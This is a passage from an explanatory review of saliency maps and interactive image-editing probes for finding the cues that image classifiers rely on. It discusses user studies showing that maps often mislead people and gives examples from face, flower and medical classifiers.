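$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

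So the map is stable if the slope of $H$ changes slowly and the weights are small. To get closer to this in deep networks, they used adversarial training, which trains the network to label an image correctly even after the small change that would most increase its error. They also added a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

The maps became more concentrated. On a standard collection of small photographs, the Gini index of the gradient maps, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution, rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Adversarial training alone made the maps less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring reduced this problem, but stability stayed below the level of ordinary training in all six combinations of dataset and map method. The clearer maps also describe a different classifier, which is less accurate than the ordinarily trained one. Accuracy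 fell from 91 to 81 per cent on the small photographs and from 96 to 67 per cent on a set of larger ones.

In one study, 65 participants rated the new maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings measure how convincing a map looks, and people can't tell from a map alone what the network used. They might well rate a neat map of the misclassified sheep as highly sufficient, even though the missing red square explains the error. To test whether the maps show the right cause, a study would need to plant known causes and count how often people identify them.

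### From a map to a corrected model

Maps could still be valuable if they helped engineers repair faulty networks. Delzer and Bender tested this by using SpRAy's groups to correct networks that relied on a shortcut. One of their methods, RR-ClArC, finds the shortcut's direction in the network's activations, as TCAV does for a concept, then retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. They ran RR-ClArC once with the true groups and once with SpRAy's.

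They compared these results with counterfactual knowledge distillation. This method alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. It doesn't use saliency maps or groups. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four combinations of label and cue, for the five versions in which SpRAy produced usable groups. "Balanced cue" means the cue was evenly spread within one of the two classes.

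| Images and cue | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true groups | RR-ClArC, SpRAy groups | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, balanced cue in one class | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark opacity | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, colour cast, balanced in one class | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
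| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

With SpRAy's groups, RR-ClArC worked well on the squares but helped only slightly with the faces and made the follicle classifier worse. Small differences in the table mean little, because most of the validation sets had only two images for each rare combination, and the researchers chose their settings using those images.

On four of these five versions, counterfactual distillation did better than every method that used SpRAy's groups. This favours editing images over sorting maps, but Bender had helped to develop counterfactual distillation. The teacher in these tests was also a second network trained on unbiased data, which gave the method information that SpRAy didn't have. Delzer and Bender argue that a human expert could be the teacher instead.

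### When a map is a reasonable tool

Saliency maps are most useful for narrowing a search. They work best when the cue is present in the images, covers a definite area, and recurs often enough to form a pattern. The cue also has to appear in a similar place each time or belong to a part that the auditor can name. The maps are much easier to interpret when the auditor can compare them with maps from a similar network that doesn't rely on the cue.

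A hospital tag on radiographs can meet all of these conditions. If the tag stands out in the audited network's maps but not in those of a network trained on balanced data, an engineer has good reason to erase it from some images and see whether the scores change. A difference in contrast between two scanners meets almost none of these conditions, so the network may be using it even if the maps look normal.

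## What do people conclude from a saliency map?

Someone who sees a bright patch on a saliency map still has to infer what it means about the model, and they can infer wrongly even if the map is accurate. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55 per cent found a benefit on at least one measure, 70 per cent found no effect on at least one, and 30 per cent found some harm. These figures count every study equally, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical tests.

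The results make more sense when we sort the studies by task. Some researchers asked people what a network had used to make its prediction, some asked them to predict its output for a new image, and others asked them whether its output was right. Only the first task directly tests whether a saliency map leads people to the true cause.

### Naming the cause

Kim and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written at the bottom. For one network, the caption always matched the picture, so every cab was captioned "cab". For others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". Each network could learn to use the object, the caption or both.

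To find out whether each network relied on the object or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all the networks, even the one trained with perfectly reliable captions. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the object and others on the caption.

Fifty online workers then saw maps from either the network trained with reliable captions or the one trained with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, covering three classes with each of two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption had been to the network and how confident they were in their answer. They correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important 52 per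 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They marked about the same share of right and wrong answers "very confident".

For cabs and the network trained with reliable captions, people wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led people to the right answer, the other did not. A user with only one kind of map could not have known whether it was leading them to the right answer.

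The experiment had no group without maps, and its test of what the networks relied on was only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the object was enough for the right label, but a caption could still have affected the output when present. Writing "cucumber" under a cab would have tested this directly. The objection is weaker for the network trained with random captions, because those captions gave it no useful information about the label. Yet people who saw its maps of cabs rated the object and the caption about equally.

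People do better when a false cue is easy to see and covers a distinct area. Müller concludes that maps help most consistently when people are looking for biases, and cites experiments in which maps made people more likely to report that a network relied on an artefact. In one of these, by Achtibat and colleagues, the maps were less useful for recognising that a network did *not* rely on the artefact. In another, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing which areas it used. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that this bias was obvious, and that the same people judged the classifier first without explanations and then with them. In the blinded study of 200 people described earlier, SmoothGrad maps made participants warier of a faulty dog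 classifier but didn't lead them to reject it.

### Predicting what the network will do

Many researchers instead ask people to predict a network's output, assuming that anyone who understands the network can do this. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs and the network's output for each. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 photographs, but never of the one they were asked about.

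Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and those without maps 55.1 per cent. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and is less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the photographs and was wrong in four of those, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Participants couldn't have known that, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network's behaviour. They found its failures especially hard to predict. When the network missed an animal, only 37 per cent of predictions across all groups were right.

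The maps changed what people noticed. Features that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 84 per cent of those named by participants with maps and 55 per cent of those named by participants without them. This helps if the network uses such features, but the researchers warn that the maps may draw attention away from the cause if the network uses contrast or lighting.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits on some images and none on others. They recruited 1,150 online workers and assigned each to one kind of explanation. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times, with new pictures each time. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the most conspicuous parts of each picture, made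 without the network, to check whether having any map made people pay more attention.

The researchers used three pairs of classes. The first was huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The second was two plant families whose leaves people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third was kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, the network was wrong on half the pictures, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the network's output. The table shows the percentage of people's predictions that were correct, averaged over the three tests, with about 30 people per group.

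| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Conspicuous areas | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significantly better results than no map. On the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly beat no map. The maps of conspicuous areas didn't help with either set of images, so the gains probably came from information about the network. This is some of the best evidence in favour of fixed maps. But on the foxes, where people needed to understand the network's mistakes, no method made a significant difference.

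In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested people with machine-learning experience on two tasks that developers face. In one, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a train or a bus. In the other, they predicted whether a network would change its answer after part of the picture was blurred. Participants saw either no maps, SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or "oracle" maps, which were artificial explanations whose highlighting followed simple rules that gave away the answer. Some groups saw maps only during training, and others also saw them during the test.

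Even the oracle map produced no significant improvement. When people had it throughout, accuracy rose from 67.8 to 75.6 per cent on the first task and from 56.9 to 68.1 per cent on the second. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with groups of about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

Participants' descriptions of the networks are more revealing. In the first task, one network had learned from wrong labels and mostly detected cars. Of the people who saw oracle maps, 42 per cent mentioned its mistakes on cars or other vehicles, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps and 13 per cent of those with real maps. In the second task, if the network originally found no train or bus, blurring never changed its answer. 83 per cent of people without maps described this pattern, but only 13 per cent of those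 with real maps did. With about six people per group, those figures are roughly five out of six and three out of 24. One Grad-CAM user wrote instead that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". Real maps seem to have distracted people from a simple rule they could find by comparing outputs.

### Right predictions from a wrong theory

People can predict a network's output without knowing what it uses. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 people, using curves instead of photographs so that nobody could rely on recognising an object. A simulated AI assigned each curve to one of two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch that mattered but didn't show whether to look for a peak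 or a valley.

The researchers varied the heat map's accuracy by moving the marked area sideways. Each person made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 more without it, and finally described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap between map and true cause | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
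| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with inaccurate maps did little better than guessing. People with perfect maps did better overall, but many stayed near chance and fewer than a third could name the rule. Of the 23 people in that group who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, 12 named the rule, nine described a wrong pattern and two described no pattern.

Baer and colleagues note that some of these people may have known the rule but been unable to describe an abstract shape. Still, the result is a reason for some caution about the husky and leaf experiments. A high score there shows that people had learned to predict the network's outputs, but some of them may have been mistaken about what produced those outputs.

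### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A third group of studies tests whether maps help people catch a network's errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a network's labels. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. One type of heat map came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. Some pictures were adversarial, with tiny changes designed to make the network fail. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

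| Information in addition to confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area that best supports the label, significantly lowered accuracy on dog breeds. None of the maps clearly helped on everyday objects either, though similar photographs did better than Grad-CAM. In a separate test of machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs averaged 77 per cent and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68 per cent, but these groups are very small.

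The maps look better if we leave out the adversarial pictures and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday objects, a simple cut-off on the network's confidence then scores 81 per cent. People who saw only the confidence scores beat it by 4 points, and people who saw heat maps beat it by 6 to 8. However, that range includes people shown a map of the most prominent object, so the extra benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier.

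In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants four heat maps of the same picture, each for a different candidate label, and asked them to choose the map for the correct label without seeing the labels' names. Each of the 19 experiments had 50 participants. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the maps barely helped people find the correct label when the network was wrong. For everyday objects, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 per cent.

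When the network was wrong about a bird, people still identified its predicted label 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps therefore gave some indication of the network's prediction but did not show that it was wrong. The study had no group without maps, because people would have had no basis for choosing among four unnamed labels.

### Why maps help in some studies and not in others

The visibility of the cause explains much of the difference between the huskies and the foxes. When a map marks snow, the cause is easy to identify because the region contains little else, but a map that marks a fox's face is as ambiguous as the map of the woodpecker's head. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more similar. Standard scores of how faithfully the maps reflected the network did not predict how useful the maps were.

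How much saliency maps help also depends on the task. Müller found that when people try to understand a model, maps tend to help more if the model is wrong, since a highlight in an odd place can reveal the error. When people classify the image themselves, maps tend to help only if the model is right, because they then point to useful evidence. The results for birds fit this second pattern. Neither pattern always holds. The foxes are an exception to the first, since their maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

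Prior knowledge can help people or mislead them. Most people can recognise everyday objects and so reject a wrong label without a map. Few can do that for dog breeds, so most people depend more on the map when judging those labels. But knowing what a horse looks like also leads people to expect a network to rely on certain parts of the image, and a map that matches this expectation can seem more informative than it is.

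### How a plausible map leads to a wrong belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects. In the earlier example of daisies and poppies, a user who recognises poppies by their shape could take marked petals as proof that the classifier does too. A fixed map never produces a result that contradicts this belief, so the user has little reason to keep looking.

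*HIVE* provides the most direct measurements of how readily people accept plausible maps. In a second task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. With everyday objects, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent.

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a convincing map of a bird is worth. It multiplies the odds that the prediction is right by

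$$\frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.724}{0.672} \approx 1.08$$

Someone who gave the prediction an 80 per cent chance of being right should therefore raise this to only about 81 per cent after finding the map convincing.

Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. Participants might have accepted most predictions even without an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of HIVE and argues that people's answers become unreliable when they have to rate vague qualities on fine scales, although it is mainly about a different type of explanation.

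The study by Nguyen and colleagues did include people who saw only confidence scores, with no explanation. On adversarial pictures of dogs, people who saw a heat map or similar photographs tended to agree with the wrong labels more often than this group did, so the explanations seem to have made people more trusting. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the maps often marked a large part of the dog's body, which would look reasonable for almost any breed. But heat maps don't always make people more trusting, since the map of the most prominent object tended to make them reject labels more often overall.

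Experts can be biased too. Müller cites interviews by Balayn and colleagues in which AI developers found an apparent problem in a few maps and then stopped looking for others. The developers also tended to assume that marked features were relevant in correctly classified pictures and irrelevant in misclassified ones. This is closer to confirmation bias in the strict sense, because an existing belief affected how the developers searched and how they interpreted the maps.

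People's sense of how well they understand a classifier is also a poor guide to how well they do. In the experiment with curves, the groups with the two least accurate maps predicted barely better than chance, yet 40 and 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with perfect maps. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered it to 3.5 once they learned their scores.

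There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people accept plausible maps too easily, but weaker evidence that they do so because of prior expectations. A better test would show everyone the same map and vary what they expected to find. The warning about spurious signals in the blinded study was close to such a test, but it did not change the median rating of the faulty model among people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

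Some recent studies can't detect the problem because they ask people which map they prefer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) first asked 43 participants to name an object from a heat map and a partly hidden picture, a task with a right answer. They then saw the full picture with its correct label and chose the heat map that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". As with the ratings of trust described earlier, they weren't told what the network had used. If it had used a watermark on a picture of a horse, they would probably still have preferred a map that marked the horse.

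## How does interactive probing work, and what has it found that maps missed?

In interactive probing, the user edits the image to test a guess about what the classifier uses, then keeps, revises or drops the guess depending on the new score.

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes an early tool for interactive probing. The user paints over part of a photograph, a program fills the gap to match the surroundings, and a small network running in the web browser classifies the result almost at once. The network correctly labelled one photograph of cars driving past moored boats as "dock". When the user replaced the masts of a couple of boats with sky, the label changed to "ocean liner".

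The result narrows the possible reasons for the changed label but doesn't settle which is right. The network may treat masts as evidence for a dock, or a boat without a mast may resemble a liner. Removing the boats would help separate these explanations, because the "ocean liner" score should then fall only if the second is right. Filling in a patch of empty sky the same size as the masts would show whether the filling alone affects the label. Cabrera and colleagues report neither of these edits.

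### Taking things out of the picture

In another photograph, a baseball player throws a ball. The user replaced the ball, the glove and the base with brown dirt, and the network still labelled the image a baseball player, though its probabilities shifted. So none of these objects was necessary for the label, though most people would have guessed that they mattered. The edit doesn't show whether the uniform, the pose or the field would have been enough on its own.

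This is occlusion with two improvements. The user removes a whole object rather than whatever lies under a grey square, and the filled-in image looks more realistic. But like covering it with a grey square, removing an object can't separate the effect of its colour from that of its shape.

The same kind of edit can also check a saliency map. *A User Interface for Explaining Machine Learning Model Explanations* (Kadir, Selim and colleagues, 2023) presents EMILE-UI, a tool that computes a map and then removes pixels in the order the map ranks them. It draws one curve for removing the most relevant pixels first and another for the least relevant first. If the map is right, the prediction should weaken early on the first curve and late on the second. A slider sets the share of pixels to remove, so the user can see what disappears when the label changes. In the paper's example, a network's prediction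 changed from "automobile" to "cat" after the tool removed pixels around the number plate.

EMILE-UI can expose a bad map. If removing the lowest-ranked pixels quickly changes the label, the map has missed something. But every edit follows the map's ranking, so the user can't test an independent guess, such as that the car's colour matters. The switch to "cat" may also be partly due to the odd picture left after removing many scattered pixels. Kadir and colleagues planned a user study but don't report one.

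### Turning parts of the network up or down

A user can also change the network's response to an image without changing the image. SemanticLens lets users do this with individual components, such as single neurons. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemanticLens as a working example of an interactive explanation system.

The user first has to find a component worth changing, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for one. For each component, the program collects the image patches that activate it most strongly. A second model, trained on pictures and their captions, converts both the patches and the user's search words into vectors. The search returns the components whose average patch vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the words. A search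 for "pasta" in a ResNet50 found one component that responds to carbonara and another that responds to dough.

For a single prediction, SemanticLens ranks the components by their relevance, using an extension of LRP. The user can then rescale the activation $a$ of any component with a slider $m$ that runs from −1 to 1:

$$a' = a\,(1+m)$$

A setting of −1 turns the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activation. Labarta and colleagues tried this on a picture of a melanoma, a skin cancer, with the word "regular" added to it. The network misclassified the picture. Component 30496 had the highest attribution of the components that responded to text, and switching it off changed the prediction back to "melanoma".

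Here an attribution method suggested a possible cause and an intervention tested it. The test was easier to interpret than most because the text was known to have been added. With an ordinary picture, switching off a component shows that it matters, but the user still has to work out what it responds to. Many components respond to several unrelated things, so the best check is to erase the suspected cue from the image as well.

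A network may still use a cue after one of its predictions has been corrected. Dreyer and colleagues searched a different melanoma classifier for components that respond to rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They permanently removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one late layer. Accuracy on clean melanoma pictures rose slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts, presumably because the remaining neurons carried much of the same information. Adding a red tint lowered accuracy on the other pictures by more than 20 per cent. Only retraining, with artefacts pasted at random onto the training pictures, greatly reduced the sensitivity.

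Another experiment by Dreyer and colleagues shows that researchers can underestimate the combined effect of cues if they test them one at a time. In a ResNet50, components relevant to the label "ox" responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people, probably because many training photographs showed farmers working with oxen. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. When the pictures contained only one cue, their "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from those for real ox photographs (AUROC above 0.98). With all three cues, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half the pictures.

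Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that developed SemanticLens, offers a public demonstration of it. Labarta and colleagues say a next step is to measure how such systems affect users' understanding.

### Editing a face with StyleGAN2

Removing objects can't answer questions about skin tone or makeup. For these, Kirchler and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images. One part of StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into a list of numbers called a style, $w$. The other part builds the image in $L$ layers, each of which receives a style:

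$$x = g(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_L)$$

In an ordinary generated image, every layer receives the same style. If some layers receive the style of a second face, the image mixes the two faces. Broadly, the early layers control pose and the shape of the face, and the later ones control colour and fine detail. Generating a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 18 layers, so the interface lets the user group neighbouring layers and change them together. For each group, the user picks one style or a blend of two.

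To edit a real photograph $x$, the program first has to find a style that reproduces it. It starts with some style and adjusts it step by step to reduce the reconstruction error $d$:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w\; d\big(x,\; g(w, \ldots, w)\big)$$

This inversion takes up to two minutes per photograph, but edits then appear almost instantly. Kirchler and colleagues could have matched the photograph more closely by fitting a separate style for each layer, but the result would have been harder to edit. Because the classifier scores a reconstruction, a careful user would check that the original photograph gets a similar score.

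The user tests a guess by choosing reference images, whose styles supply the edits. To test whether makeup affects the score, the user picks faces of similar age, orientation and perceived gender that differ mainly in makeup. This choice strongly affects what the user can discover, because a property that doesn't vary among the references can't vary in the edits. The interface sorts the edited faces by score and prints the score above each one.

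Scores run from −1 ("not smiling") to 1 ("smiling"). To get them, Kirchler and colleagues replaced the last step of the trained classifier. The usual step turns the raw score $s$ into a probability $p$, whereas theirs turns it into a displayed score $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad t = \tanh(s)$$

This makes uncertain predictions look more decisive than they are. A raw score of 0.5 means a 62 per cent probability of "smiling" but appears as 0.46, almost halfway from undecided to certain. It also almost hides large changes in high raw scores. A fall from 6 to 3 lowers the displayed score by only 0.005.

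### Five faces and a smile classifier

The smile classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, trained on celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection. It classified 93.6 per cent of validation images correctly. Kirchler and colleagues probed it with five faces from another collection and compared the results with four kinds of saliency map: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. All four mainly marked the mouth and, to some extent, the eyes. Integrated Gradients also marked the cheeks.

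The edits gave a less tidy picture. A dash means that Kirchler and colleagues don't discuss that edit for that face.

| Face | Before editing | Mouth | Skin tone or lighting | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very uncertain | – | Darker skin and hair: confident "not smiling" | Confident "smiling" |
| 2 | Very confident "smiling" | Closed: hardly any change | Darker skin: no change | – |
| 3 | "Not smiling" | Slight smile added: "smiling" | Darker skin: more confident "not smiling" | Small shift towards "smiling" |
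| 4 | Very uncertain | – | Lighter skin and brighter image: "smiling" | "Not smiling" |
| 5 | "Smiling" | Closed: hardly any change | Hardly any change | – |

Face 3 supports the maps, since changing the mouth changed the label. The labels of faces 1 and 4 depended on skin, light or makeup while the expression stayed nearly the same, which none of the maps showed. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that makeup counts towards "smiling" because female celebrities at public events tend to wear makeup and to smile. They could have checked this by counting how often the two occur together, since the photographs have labels for both. Makeup had the opposite effect on face 4, which might mean that its effect depends on skin colour, but one face is very little evidence.

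The way scores are displayed may explain part of the pattern. Skin tone had a large effect on the uncertain faces and none on the very confident one. Suppose that darker skin lowered the raw score by 3 on every face. The displayed score would fall from 0.20 to −0.99 for a face with a raw score of 0.2, but stay at 1.00 for a face with a raw score of 6. Closing the mouth may also have weakened the evidence for a smile considerably without changing a displayed score already close to 1. Comparing raw scores would settle whether the display hid these effects.

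The maps may also have marked the right place. The edits recoloured the whole face, but the classifier may have reacted only to the skin around the mouth. Kirchler and colleagues doubt that the maps reflected skin colour, because the maps left out the forehead and neck. A further probe could recolour only the forehead, then only the area around the mouth. If only the second edit changed the score, the maps would have marked the right location but failed to show which property mattered.

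The comparison could also have been a harder test for the probes. Half the maps came from methods already in doubt, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps had barely changed in earlier tests when a network was randomised. Gradient maps also describe the effect of tiny changes to an image, so they don't directly address the effect of a large change in skin tone.

Kirchler and colleagues also tried automatic edits. They trained a simple classifier on 20,000 generated faces to find the direction in StyleGAN2's code that corresponds to makeup, and did the same for smiling, age, perceived gender and skin colour. Moving a face along the makeup direction also changed its shape and expression, so the effects they had found by hand were no longer apparent. A person can notice and reject such an entangled edit, though the researchers also missed small unwanted changes, such as slightly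 larger eyes in the darker version of face 1.

### Age, perceived gender and flowers

For age, they probed FairFace, a published model that sorts faces into age brackets. They estimated age in years by averaging the bracket centres, weighted by the model's probabilities. The maps for four photographs highlighted most of the image, with perhaps some emphasis on the forehead and hair in the Guided Grad-CAM maps. The edits gave more specific results. Greying the hair raised the estimate considerably for one face, and so did giving a child more hair, although that edit slightly altered the child's features. Changes in clothing colour and lighting had noticeable effects. Removing glasses or facial hair had no consistent effect. Darkening the skin slightly raised the estimate for one person and had no clear effect in the other photographs where they tried it.

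FairFace also classifies perceived gender as male or female. Kirchler and colleagues object to this premise but tested the model because such classifiers are in use. For two faces, the maps gave some weight to the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, but the edits suggested that the classifier relied on hair instead. Shortening the first person's hair gave a moderately confident "male", even with makeup added, and removing most of that person's facial hair changed the label to "female". Lengthening the second person's hair moved the score towards "female". Makeup hardly changed the first person's score. The second person's score moved towards "male" after an edit that added makeup but also brightened the lighting.

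The flower classifiers show how a sequence of probes can rule out a simple rule. One network separated sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, which have yellow petals around a dark centre. Changing the shade of yellow made little difference. But when two flowers had almost identical petals, the network labelled the one with the darker, slightly smaller centre a "black-eyed Susan" and the other a "sunflower". Further edits showed that the size of the centre didn't decide the label by itself, since a large centre wasn't enough for "black-eyed Susan" and a small one wasn't enough for "sunflower". The classifier for daisies and poppies didn't follow a simple rule either. Besides calling the white-petalled flower a poppy, it labelled another flower a daisy with moderate confidence even though its colours were closer to a poppy's.

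These two networks were trained on only 86 and 113 photographs, so larger classifiers may behave differently. Kirchler and colleagues don't report any maps for the flowers, so we can't tell from these cases whether maps would have missed what probing found.

### How strong this evidence is

Testing an edit on a single image requires no statistics, because the network always gives the same output for the same image. If the edit changes the label, the network is sensitive to that edit. It is harder to tell which part of the edit was responsible and whether the edit would have the same effect on other images.

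Kirchler and colleagues chose the faces, the reference images and the edits themselves, and they show snapshots of their sessions. They describe the effect of makeup on three of the five faces in the smile study, where it raised the score on two and lowered it on one. They ran no statistical tests. Even if makeup had raised the score on all five faces, a test of whether the direction was due to chance would give a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.06$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. We can't estimate from these cases how often the classifier confuses makeup with a smile.

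The researchers also didn't plant a known cause in the smile classifier. Nobody knows what it relies on most, so there is no way to check whether the researchers found that cause or only several lesser influences. They did the probing themselves and ran no trial in which some people saw maps, others edited images, and both groups had to name the cause. The examples from Cabrera and colleagues have the same gaps. In the melanoma example from Labarta and colleagues, the misleading word was a known addition, but the example is a single picture, and they report no user trial either.

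Kirchler and colleagues report other limits. StyleGAN2 needs at least several thousand training images and works best on standardised pictures, such as cropped faces or medical scans. It tends to reproduce people from under-represented groups less well. They also warn that confirmation bias can persist, because people who are able to test a belief may not do so.

### Newer image editors

Newer tools don't require training a generator for each kind of picture. Most use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. These models can edit a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise in a way that introduces the desired change. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses ready-made editors that follow written instructions, such as turning a young person into a young man while keeping everything else the same. It makes these edits to create training images that break a link between a label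 and an irrelevant attribute, but the same edits could serve as probes.

Written instructions also make it easier to repeat an edit on many images. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses the same instruction for every photograph, varying only the requested race and gender. The instruction includes a request to preserve the expression, pose, clothing and background. The study tests models that answer questions about pictures, not image classifiers, but the same procedure could test a smile classifier on hundreds of faces instead of five.

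Users still have to think of the right property to test. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, hand part of this job to a model that processes both images and text. It looks at sample pictures and lists attributes, from broad groups such as facial hair down to particular styles of beard. A diffusion model then adds each attribute to a set of $N$ images $x_i$, and the program averages the classifier's score $C$ over the edited images:

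$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big)$$

Here $g(x_i, s)$ is image $i$ with attribute $s$ added. The program keeps the highest-scoring groups and tests more specific attributes within them. For a classifier of retinal disease, it found "macular hole", a specific defect at the centre of the retina, whereas an older method based on a purpose-built generator had found more general signs. The program drops groups with low average scores, so it can miss an attribute that matters if most others in its group don't.

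In another approach, the user chooses where to edit the image and the program chooses how. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which the user marks a region with a brush and names a target label. A generator, guided by the classifier's gradients, then repaints only that region to try to produce that label. Giving either a cat's paws or its snout a tiger's colouring was enough to change the label from "cat" to "tiger". In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a courgette changed the label for the whole picture.

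This restriction guarantees that nothing outside the region caused the change, but it doesn't show that the region was the reason for the original label. Sobieski and colleagues also tried regions of random shape and position covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image, and the tool still changed between 88 and 97 per cent of the labels, depending on the pair of classes. If almost any sizeable region will do, changing the label by editing the paws is little evidence that the paws mattered more than other parts of the image. It does show that a tiger's colouring on the paws alone can be enough to change the label.

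An editor can also fail to make the change the user asked for. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch named attributes of a face on and off. When the researchers used it to add beards to women, a combination that was rare in the training data, a separate classifier detected the beard in only 1.3 per cent of the results, compared with 74.8 per cent for an older method. Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage because the older method's bearded women looked unnatural, but it is a serious drawback for probing. A user who looked only at the score from the classifier being probed would see no change and might conclude that it ignores beards, even though the edited picture didn't contain one. Rare combinations are also the best for separating a real cause from a cue that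 usually accompanies it.

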